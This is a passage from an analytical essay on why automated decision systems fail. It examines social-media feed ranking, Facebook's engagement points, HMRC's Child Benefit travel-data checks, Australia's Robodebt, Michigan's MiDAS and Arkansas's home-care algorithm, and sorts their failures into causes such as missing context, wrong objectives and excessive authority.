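Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2.1-degree effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Participants' anger and sadness changed while using X, but the survey afterwards found no lasting effect on emotions. Neither experiment measurably changed likes, reposts or time spent on X.

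These results seem to conflict with a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, in which switching people to a chronological feed had no significant effect on polarisation. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain sees the new study as a direct challenge to that work. But both findings could be right, because a chronological feed changes many things at once and removes hostile posts only incidentally, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted those posts.

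### Objective, information or both

The three repairs differ in how much they changed the objective and the information.

| Repair | Change to the objective | Change to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Obermeyer and colleagues: new target for patients | An index of health and cost replaced cost | None when scoring a patient |
| Milli and colleagues: feed by stated preference | What users say they want replaced engagement | Users' answers about each tweet |
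| Piccardi and colleagues: reordered feed | A rule about hostile posts added to X's ranking | Hostility scores, worked out from text that X already had |

The repair to the hospital program changed only the objective. Milli and colleagues had to change both the objective and the data, because ranking tweets by users' answers requires asking users for them.

Piccardi and colleagues also changed both, but the objective was probably the more important change. They found that flagged posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political posts, so the hostility scores would have been of little use to a program that still maximised engagement. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes its method as turning social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into objectives.

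None of these studies tested for context ignorance directly, by adding information while keeping the objective fixed. A company could do this by comparing two ranking systems with the same objective, such as satisfaction in a later survey. One would learn from behaviour alone, and the other from behaviour and earlier survey answers. Any difference in satisfaction would measure the value of the missing information. Milli and colleagues report that many companies already predict survey answers and give those predictions a small role in ranking, so some may have the necessary data.

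### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's own staff gave the company the missing information. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would encourage interaction between friends and family, which he said would improve users' well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, describes what followed, based on internal documents.

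Facebook scored "meaningful social interactions" with points. Before adjusting for how the people were connected, it gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. The reported point system did not distinguish friendly comments from furious ones.

The documents also show a less public motive, the fall in comments, likes and reshares during 2017. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the company quickly drew up the plan that December. The new ranking slowed the fall in comments and had a mostly positive effect on the number of people using Facebook each day.

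In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained that its most divisive posts were spreading furthest. An internal report from April 2019 quoted a Polish party's social media team as estimating that the change had moved its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Neither source is neutral, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and parties may prefer to blame Facebook for their own tone. But Facebook's own researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

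Staff proposed removing a boost for posts that the program predicted would travel through long chains of reshares. In early tests on civic and health information, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo of April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a significant loss of the interactions that the points measured. In 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

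James Barnes, a former employee, told the newspaper that Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together and had not understood how the change might backfire. Missing knowledge therefore plausibly explains the original decision in 2018, but not the one in 2020, when Zuckerberg had heard the staff's findings and weighed them against engagement. By then the points may have served the company's aims well enough, even though they did not match what many users wanted.

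## Child Benefit and airline records

Facebook's staff found the faults in its points system after the company had started using it. Staff at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, knew from the start that a new source of data would make some parents look like emigrants when they were not. In autumn 2025 HMRC used that data to stop the Child Benefit of almost 24,000 families, about 14,400 of whom were entitled to it.

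HMRC pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom, but after approving a claim for a newborn, HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child is 16. If the family moves abroad and doesn't report it, the payments can continue for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find such families using travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

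### What the records leave out

The records came mainly from Advance Passenger Information, which airlines send to the Home Office before a journey. They show who intended to travel. Britain does not collect border control data when people leave, and its data on people entering were not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. The Home Office looked for claimants who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

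A family that checks in for a flight and then stays at home can leave the same record as a family that emigrates, with one departure and no return. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes two women who lost their Child Benefit, one whose child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate and another who missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Other people flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, but the search covered only flights.

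The Home Office had told HMRC to use the data only as a starting point for enquiries, and not to decide from it alone where somebody lived. Both departments therefore knew that the domain assumption, that a departure without a recorded return means emigration, was sometimes false.

### The pilot and the rollout

In a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. Experienced staff then looked for signs that each person still had a job in Britain by searching the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. This check removed 12 per cent of the matches, and other checks, such as whether the claimant had died, removed another 2 per cent. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 people, immediately suspending their payments and asking for proof of residence.

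It judged 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit enquiries. Based on the pilot, it predicted that a wider programme would save about £14 for every £1 spent.

The rollout began in August 2025 with three changes. Staff moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, because HMRC had learned it needed more information about those who might still qualify under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the European Union. The Home Office searched for absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months. HMRC had not planned the longer search and noticed it only after the rollout began.

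By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries. The National Audit Office compared their outcomes as of April 2026 with those of the pilot.

| | Pilot | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

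The PAYE figure for the pilot is 13 per cent here because the comparison leaves out matches that other checks had already removed.

### Why the ineligible share fell

Moving the employment check should account for little of the fall from 54 to 38 per cent, because both figures include people cleared by PAYE. The move did change how people with jobs were treated. They were not contacted in the pilot, but in the rollout they lost their payments until somebody looked at their records.

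The longer search is a more likely reason for the fall. Five years of records contain more cancelled trips and unrecorded returns than one year does, and they led HMRC to question some claims for children born after the supposed absence. HMRC itself points to its decision during the rollout to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of proof. HMRC also used a simpler PAYE check than in the pilot, and the simpler check tended to favour the claimant. Some of the people HMRC cleared may therefore have been ineligible.

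The long form could have had the opposite effect, because HMRC ends payments to people who do not reply, and an eligible parent who gave up on the questions would count as ineligible. The pilot had this problem too. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14 per cent of those deemed ineligible in the pilot later had the decision overturned. A telephone call and a failure to reply are both weak evidence of where someone lives, so neither percentage reliably measures how many claimants had emigrated.

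The rollout's own cases are a better test of the missing check. If staff had first cleared the 5,327 people with jobs, they would have opened 18,467 enquiries and suspended the payments of 8,829 eligible people instead of 14,156, a reduction of 38 per cent.

This estimate is rough. Some employed people had probably proved their eligibility before staff looked at their PAYE records, and in *Child Benefit*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Tomlinson (2026) said that HMRC could not completely separate the people cleared by PAYE from those cleared by their own evidence. But the PAYE check could not have prevented all the harm, because it does not cover people who are self-employed or living on benefits, who make up most cases according to The Detail.

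### Early counts near 8 per cent

For several months the rollout appeared to have found hardly any ineligible people. A letter to the Treasury Committee from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, shows why (Marks, 2026). The figures below are from the letter, in which Marks rounds them to the nearest hundred.

| Month | Confirmed eligible | Confirmed ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases | Still open |
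|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% | 20,800 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% | 5,700 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% | 500 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% | 100 |

Eligible families who had lost their income had good reason to call at once, so HMRC could close their cases quickly. People who had moved abroad had little reason to reply, and their cases stayed open until the deadlines, which HMRC had extended by four weeks. The first cases to close were therefore a sample biased towards eligible families. Between December and July, the number of people confirmed as ineligible rose by 8,300, most of the 10,000 who had still been waiting for a decision.

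Recording errors inflated the early figures. Marks told the Treasury Committee in January that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 people, or 71 per cent, as eligible (*Oral evidence*, 2026), which is more than the final total of 14,400. He later explained that HMRC had included cases it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's summary in *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

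Officials had also erred in the other direction. In an internal paper from mid-November 2025, which The Detail obtained, they still expected about 64 per cent of the cases to be ineligible. That is close to the pilot's 61 per cent, but the pilot's enquiries had excluded people with jobs.

### Home through Dublin

The error was greatest in Northern Ireland. Of the 826 claimants there whom HMRC investigated, it confirmed 744 as eligible, or 90 per cent.

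Dublin Airport is convenient for many people in Northern Ireland. A family might fly to Spain from Belfast, land in Dublin on the way back and drive home across the border. The Home Office would have a record of the flight out, but it has no data from Dublin Airport, and British and Irish citizens can cross the land border freely. The family would appear never to have come back.

Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had looked at only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. This explanation is not convincing. If 90 per cent of those people were eligible, that would be about 126 people, compared with about 64 at the pilot's overall rate. Anyone who counted Northern Ireland separately would have noticed such a large difference. The rate may have been lower in the pilot, though, because it searched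 only one year of records.

Northern Ireland had little effect on the national result, however. Without its 826 cases, the ineligible share for the rollout would have been about 40 per cent instead of 39.

### Who had the missing facts

HMRC staff suspended each payment by hand. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC did not use automated decisions to open enquiries or stop payments. But a person can correct a computer's output only by knowing something the computer does not. The call screeners in Allegheny County had heard the caller, whereas HMRC's temporary staff had little information beyond the match and their guidance when they suspended a payment.

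Most of the missing facts were available somewhere, and HMRC dealt with them in different ways when it restarted the programme in March 2026.

| Missing fact | Who had it in 2025 | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant still had a job in Britain | HMRC, in PAYE records | Staff check PAYE before opening an enquiry |
| The claimant came back by ferry or train | The Home Office | The search includes sea and rail crossings |
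| The child was born after the supposed absence | HMRC, in Child Benefit records | Staff remove these cases |
| The claimant came home through Dublin | The claimant | HMRC excludes Northern Ireland claimants travelling to Ireland |
| The claimant never boarded the flight | The claimant, and presumably the airline | HMRC waits at least a month for evidence before suspending payment |

Checking jobs, crossings and birth dates adds knowledge. Excluding travellers to Ireland and waiting for a reply limit what HMRC will do without knowledge.

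The exclusion for Northern Ireland looks incomplete. HMRC at first excluded everyone there, but in April 2026 it reinstated people who had travelled to countries other than Ireland, because they were ineligible at a similar rate to people in the rest of the United Kingdom. A family that flew from Belfast to Spain and returned through Dublin could therefore still receive a letter, unless the employment check cleared them first.

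### Savings, staffing and governance

Missing information explains why particular families lost their payments, but not why HMRC went ahead without using information it already had. HMRC may have done so because it judged the programme by the wrong measure. It had forecast savings of £366 million over five years, and it tracked how many ineligible claims it found and how much money it saved. It had no direct measures or targets for how claimants fared. HMRC expected in its assessment before the rollout that eligible people would face only a "small additional administrational burden".

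The aim of saving money doesn't explain well why the employment check was moved, because keeping it would have helped avoid enquiries into people who still lived and worked in Britain, which take up staff time and save nothing. That aim better explains why payments were suspended before any questions were asked, since this stops money going to ineligible people sooner. The internal paper also defended suspension as a way of prompting claimants to get in touch. Families then had to disprove an inference while their payments were stopped. People in Australia also had to disprove an inference when the Robodebt scheme averaged their incomes.

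The financial gain from suspending first was probably small. At the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for one child, a month's delay costs about £117 for each ineligible family. For 9,300 families that comes to about £1.1 million, or £1.8 million if each has two children. HMRC put the savings from the rollout at £60 million. Giving everyone a month to reply would therefore have cost 2 or 3 per cent of that, and HMRC might have recovered some of the cost later as overpayments. Even modest concern for the 14,400 eligible families would have justified the wait.

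HMRC moved the employment check mainly because of staffing. It had planned to use tax credits staff who were experienced in such enquiries, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading PAYE records takes some judgement, since payments may have gaps or come from a former employer's pension, and HMRC thought this too complicated for the temporary staff. At the January hearing, Marks described the change as an attempt to "streamline" the operation and accepted that the judgement had been wrong.

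Weak governance allowed the decision. Staff made it at a workshop in May 2025 without a formal risk assessment, and no senior official was responsible for the whole programme. Internal auditors criticised both failings that December.

Staffing and governance explain how the information came to be missing, so they do not compete with missing information as causes. Restoring the check fixes this programme, while better governance might prevent a similar mistake in the next one, where a quite different fact could be missing.

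There is less evidence for a software defect. The closest thing to one is the unplanned five-year search, but the data-sharing agreement allowed it, and the National Audit Office does not say whether anyone had specified a shorter period for the rollout.

The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announced a parliamentary inquiry into the programme and invited evidence until 3 July 2026. The committee has apparently not published findings yet. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, had already praised the pilot and criticised the rollout, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*.

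### Asking before suspending

HMRC also asked claimants for evidence in 2025, but it stopped their payments before they could answer. Under the 2026 process, they have at least a month to reply. If they don't reply, HMRC suspends payment and gives them another month before it decides.

By the repair test, either more knowledge or less authority would have prevented many of the wrongful suspensions. With the employment check, people with jobs would not even have received the letter. The month's notice would have protected any eligible family that replied in time, including the one at the departure gate, whose situation government records were unlikely to reveal. These families would still have had to find tickets and bank statements, and notice does little for people who miss the letter or cannot cope with it.

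HMRC made both changes at once, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. Estimating this would require knowing how many eligible people fail to reply within a month, and HMRC could not even calculate the average time it took to restore payments in 2025.

The results so far are also weaker evidence of accuracy than HMRC suggests. By 27 July 2026 it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the claimants in the closed enquiries were ineligible, which Marks contrasts with 39 per cent in the rollout. But the new enquiries exclude people whom the PAYE check clears. Excluding the same group from the rollout's figures raises its ineligible share to about 50 per cent, so the other improvements to the search have not yet visibly raised that share. The new figure may also change considerably, because about five in six cases are still open and the early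 closures in 2025 were a poor guide to the rest.

Marks now expects the programme to save less than the £350 million the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the shortfall, HMRC is discussing a longer search period with the Home Office. This time HMRC plans to exclude absences that ended before the family's claim began, and to avoid investigating people twice for the same risk.

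## Robodebt, Michigan and Arkansas

HMRC inferred from missing return flights that families had emigrated. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) made a bolder inference, estimating people's fortnightly earnings from their annual earnings. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

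### Dividing a year by 26

Australian law sets unemployment and student benefits by what a person actually earns in each fortnight. The tax office's records show only what an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used the annual figure anyway. The royal commission that investigated it described the steps in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023):

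1. DHS compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had declared while on benefit.
2. If the figures differed, DHS told the person to go online and explain why.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the program divided that figure equally among the fortnights it covered.
4. If the equal share was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the program recorded an overpayment and DHS demanded the money back, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

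Suppose that a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit. She correctly declares that she earned nothing while on benefit. Her annual income is $26,000, so the program gives her an average of $1,000 a fortnight. It therefore treats her as having failed to declare

13 × $1,000 = $13,000

Her debt would be smaller than that, because benefits fall gradually as income rises. If she received $500 a fortnight and lost 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $100 (an invented rule), the program would calculate that she should have lost $450 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the debt would come to $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty, although she owes nothing.

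Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, was in almost this position. She had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and then claimed a student benefit. The comparison in step 1 was likely to flag people like her. Someone who was on benefit all year and declared everything would have a total that matched the employer's, but if they had also worked before or after claiming, the two totals could differ even if they had reported honestly.

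No formula could have reliably determined from the annual figure who owed money. A man who earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight and declared none of it would have the same tax record and declarations as the woman in the example, but only he would owe money.

### How few people had steady earnings

Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, analysed official records for the royal commission to see how often the assumption of equal fortnights was true. In an article republished by Austaxpolicy, he reported that, among people with earnings, income was stable over the whole year for under 3 per cent of those on youth payments, about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5 to 10 per cent of those on parenting payments.

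The variations were also large. Of the people whose income varied, more than 90 per cent had periods when it differed from their average by more than $100 a fortnight, and more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed by more than $200.

These figures show that the domain assumption was almost always false, but they do not show how many of the debts were wrong. Some people had been overpaid. The 2026 court settlement has a separate category for people whose debts, once DHS recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the amount it had recovered.

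The designers could have seen the problem without Whiteford's analysis, because Australia had changed its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, which tends to produce uneven earnings. Whiteford wrote about the averaging in 2017 and told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

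### What the old process had supplied

DHS had compared tax records with declared income for years before Robodebt, but it had treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, DHS planned almost 867,000 reviews covering three past financial years and expected most to need no staff.

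The new scheme used the same proxy as the old process but dropped the step that supplied the missing fact, much as HMRC later did with its employment check. The scheme also gave the program far more authority. Recipients now had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for work from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

People's failure to reply was poor evidence that they owed a debt, because DHS wrote to addresses that could be years out of date. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017, DHS had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

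The repair test points to missing information. With payslips for each fortnight, a program with the same aim of recovering overpayments would have found that the woman in the example owed nothing. The online system also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Fixing these bugs would have corrected some debts but not the woman's, because the program was dividing her income as its designers intended.

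### Warnings that officials set aside

Officials had been told about the scheme's flaw before it began, so it may seem odd to blame ignorance. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff warned that debts calculated this way could be wrong. In February 2015 DHS told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and said no legislation was required.

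More warnings followed. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned. DHS corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. In August 2018, outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but the government neither had it completed nor acted on it. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser said that an average could not establish a debt.

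These officials knew the general fact that many people's earnings vary. The program lacked particular facts about each person, such as what the woman in the example had earned in her twentieth fortnight. Officials did not know that either, but she and her former employer did. Supplying that figure would have prevented a wrongful debt, so this was still context ignorance, and it still caused harm.

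Telling the officials that casual workers have uneven incomes would not have prevented the scheme as a whole, because they already knew this. They could have prevented it by using that general fact to limit the program's authority, for example by letting it open an enquiry but not raise a debt.

Robodebt could also be explained by a wrong objective. If DHS had given enough weight to the harm of a false debt, it would not have let a program with only annual figures raise any debts. The royal commission found that public servants had gone to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", and the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. This explanation is more persuasive from the start of 2017, when newspapers were reporting many demonstrably false debts and DHS carried on. Although context ignorance explains why the program got so many people's debts wrong,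 it does not explain why the government kept using the program for almost three more years.

### Corruption findings and compensation

Investigators still disagree about what some of the officials believed in 2015. The royal commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan no longer needed new legislation. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published after private hearings with 39 witnesses, accepts that two DHS officials honestly saw no difference in principle between automatic averaging and the averaging that staff had occasionally used as a last resort. It also concludes that two DSS officials at first thought legislation was necessary but changed their minds before the proposal reached Cabinet.

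The anti-corruption investigators found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS staff in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. The other, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. The investigators cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. They did not refer anyone for prosecution, because much of the evidence would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

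They did find a different kind of ignorance. The main reasons they gave for the general manager's conduct included his department's "profound ignorance of social security law", a rushed timetable and pressure from a superior. As with the robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea, the designers lacked knowledge, but here another department had it and the general manager misled that department's staff.

The government refunded the money it had recovered through averaging and, in 2021, settled a class action for a further $112 million. After documents came out at the royal commission, claimants reopened the case to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. The two sides signed a new agreement in September 2025, and Justice Jonathan Beach approved it on 23 June 2026.

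Under the Robodebt settlement, the government will pay up to a further $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion for the scheme. Many claimants can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which may take until July 2028. People who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them can also claim if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. In September 2026 Parliament passed a bill, listed in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), to keep the payments from affecting people's benefits. The bill also makes the payments tax free, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt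 victims to be tax free*.

Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on whether officials committed misfeasance. But Beach said the case for it grew stronger from 2017, when the scheme's problems were apparent.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan went further than Australia by treating unexplained differences as fraud. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with employers' records. For almost two years the agency could use MiDAS to find a person guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

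MiDAS used averages too. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that the system could spread a quarter's income over every week in it, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of those weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job would appear to be earning $500 a week while she claimed benefits.

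When MiDAS found a difference, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire due within ten days. One question asked whether the person had intentionally provided false information. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), certain answers produced an automatic finding of fraud, and so did failing to return the form. The agency could then seize wages and tax refunds to collect the debt and a penalty. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, puts the penalty at four times the overpayment and calls it the highest in the country.

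MiDAS could accuse claimants of fraud even when they had hidden nothing. Northern Express (2025) describes a woman named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She had to report weekly income, so she divided each payment in two. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name. Martin had done the averaging and the state had the exact figures, but the program still had no evidence that she meant to deceive anyone.

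### Two reviews of MiDAS

The best-known figure for MiDAS's errors, 93 per cent, is the share of reviewed cases that were not fraud. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the state had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged as fraudulent, and 20,965 of those reviewed were not fraud.

A larger review followed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports on 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed.

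| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these percentages imply that about 44,100 findings, or 70 per cent, were wrong. Involving investigators seems to have helped, but the comparison is not a fair test because the cases they handled may have differed from the rest. Even when people looked at a case before the agency accused somebody of fraud, they got it wrong almost half the time.

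The state described two causes of the errors. In most of the reversed cases, it said, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the employer had reported wages for a quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them during the weeks of the claim.

According to the newspaper's investigation, a third cause was that some records were lost in the move from the agency's 30-year-old computer system and MiDAS could not read documents that claimants had posted or faxed. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had told the agency that he had quit his job in August 2013, but MiDAS accused him of fraud. At his appeal, the agency's representative conceded that Kester had not committed fraud, and the judge blamed a "glitch" in the new system.

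| Part of the failure | Change that would have helped | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS spread quarterly wages over weeks without work | Wages for each week | Context ignorance |
| Reports sent to the agency did not reach MiDAS | A working transfer of old records and scanned forms | Mostly a software defect |
| MiDAS treated a mismatch or an unreturned form as fraud | Evidence of what the person intended, or no power to find fraud without it | Context ignorance, combined with too much authority |

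The presumption of fraud apparently did the most damage. Even with exact weekly wages and perfect software, MiDAS would still have made most of the false findings, because those people had been overpaid by mistake and it would have classified the overpayments as fraud. This conclusion relies on the agency's own account, which does not give the number of people in each group. The agency also had some reason to favour that account, since it suggests that most of the accused did owe money.

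Fraud depends on intent, which neither a wage record nor an unreturned form shows, so no rule that relied on them could have told a confused claimant from a dishonest one. That is a reason to call the presumption context ignorance, but the label is debatable, because a critic could say the designers simply wrote a bad rule. In an opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, said he had advised against the rules for finding fraud because he wanted findings to rest on substantial evidence. His advice was not followed.

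### Arkansas's home-care hours

The program Arkansas used to allocate home care had both coding errors and a disputed design, and correcting the code did not settle the dispute. In 2016 the state began using it to decide how many hours of help at home elderly and disabled people would get each week. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. They now asked a fixed list of questions instead, and the program used the answers to place each person in a group with a set number of hours.

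Colin Lecher described the results in The Verge in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. The program gave her 32, although her condition had not improved.

Two errors came to light when clients of Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the system in court. The software company had used a version of the method that left out diabetes-related problems, and the program did not handle cerebral palsy correctly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, most of whom received too few hours. Correcting these software defects would put the affected people in the groups the method's designers intended.

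It would not show that the hours for each group were enough. They could fall short in two ways. Suppose a group gets 30 hours, and one member needs 20 while another needs 40. The average is right, but the program has no information that distinguishes the two people, so one of them goes without 10 hours of help. A nurse who visited both could correct this, which makes it context ignorance. But if everyone in the group needs 40 hours, more information about each person would not help, and the state would have to raise the group's hours. The cause would then be a wrong objective, or a decision to spend less than people need.

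Both could have been true in Arkansas, and the published accounts do not show how much each contributed. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the challenge, describes at least one clear example of missing context. An assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the person had no foot. The answer was literally true, but the program had no way to detect the amputation. A nurse free to use her judgement would have been very unlikely to conclude that this person needed less help.

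### What courts and inquiries called the cause

The Arkansas case ended in May 2018, when a state judge struck down the new system because officials had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. He did not rule on whether the code was correct or the hours were sufficient.

Courts usually ask whether somebody broke a legal duty rather than which part of a system failed. The table compares the findings of courts and other official bodies with the four causes.

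| Who examined the case | What they identified | Nearest of the four causes |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's royal commission | Inaccurate and unlawful averaging, dishonesty and haste | Context ignorance, for the averaging only |
| Australia's anti-corruption commission | Two officials who misled others, ignorance of the law and pressure | None |
| US Department of Labor | Automated findings of fraud without a full investigation | Context ignorance |
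| Michigan's courts | A possible breach of the right to due process | Context ignorance, in part |
| Arkansas state court | No proper public notice of the new rule | None |

Lack of due process comes closest to context ignorance, because a fair hearing lets a person supply facts that the decision-maker lacks. The US Department of Labor made this connection almost explicitly in September 2015, when it told Michigan that a finding of fraud required a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegation, and that an automated system could not make the decision.

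In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), claimants argued that the agency had violated their right to due process. The Michigan Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that such claimants could seek damages. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022), the decision opened the way for about 40,000 workers to do so. But in a federal appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of two of the agency's supervisors because the four remaining claimants had been offered several protections before losing any benefits and had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

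This ruling shows how the legal category differs from context ignorance. An agency can give people enough chances to object to satisfy a court and still learn nothing, if they do not understand the questions or never see them. Robodebt also gave everyone a chance to correct the record, but most people who used the online system still ended up with a debt based on an average.

The lawsuits did raise one question that resembles the repair test. To win damages, the federal claimants had to prove that each defendant's conduct was a "cause in fact" of their injuries, which generally means that the injuries would not have happened without it. Two companies that helped build MiDAS argued that they had caused no harm, and the district judge found enough evidence against them for that issue to go to trial. But the legal test compares what happened with what would have happened if a person or company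 had acted differently. A company's conduct might be a cause in fact whether it wrote faulty code or built a bad rule exactly as the agency had ordered, and an engineer would have to fix those two problems differently.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) came nearest to an engineer's approach in its recommendations. It asked agencies to document the assumptions behind future plans to recover money, though mainly so that other officials could check the expected savings. It also called for governments to publish the rules that automated systems follow, so that independent experts can examine them. If DHS had published its rules in 2015, someone like Whiteford could have read, before DHS sent the first letter, that it planned to divide annual incomes into equal fortnights.

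## How far investigators agree on causes

The royal commission on Robodebt wanted independent experts to examine the rules of automated systems, but experts who examine the same failure often disagree about its cause. If they cannot agree on whether a system lacked a fact, context ignorance may be a clear category only in invented examples.

### Almost four causes per incident

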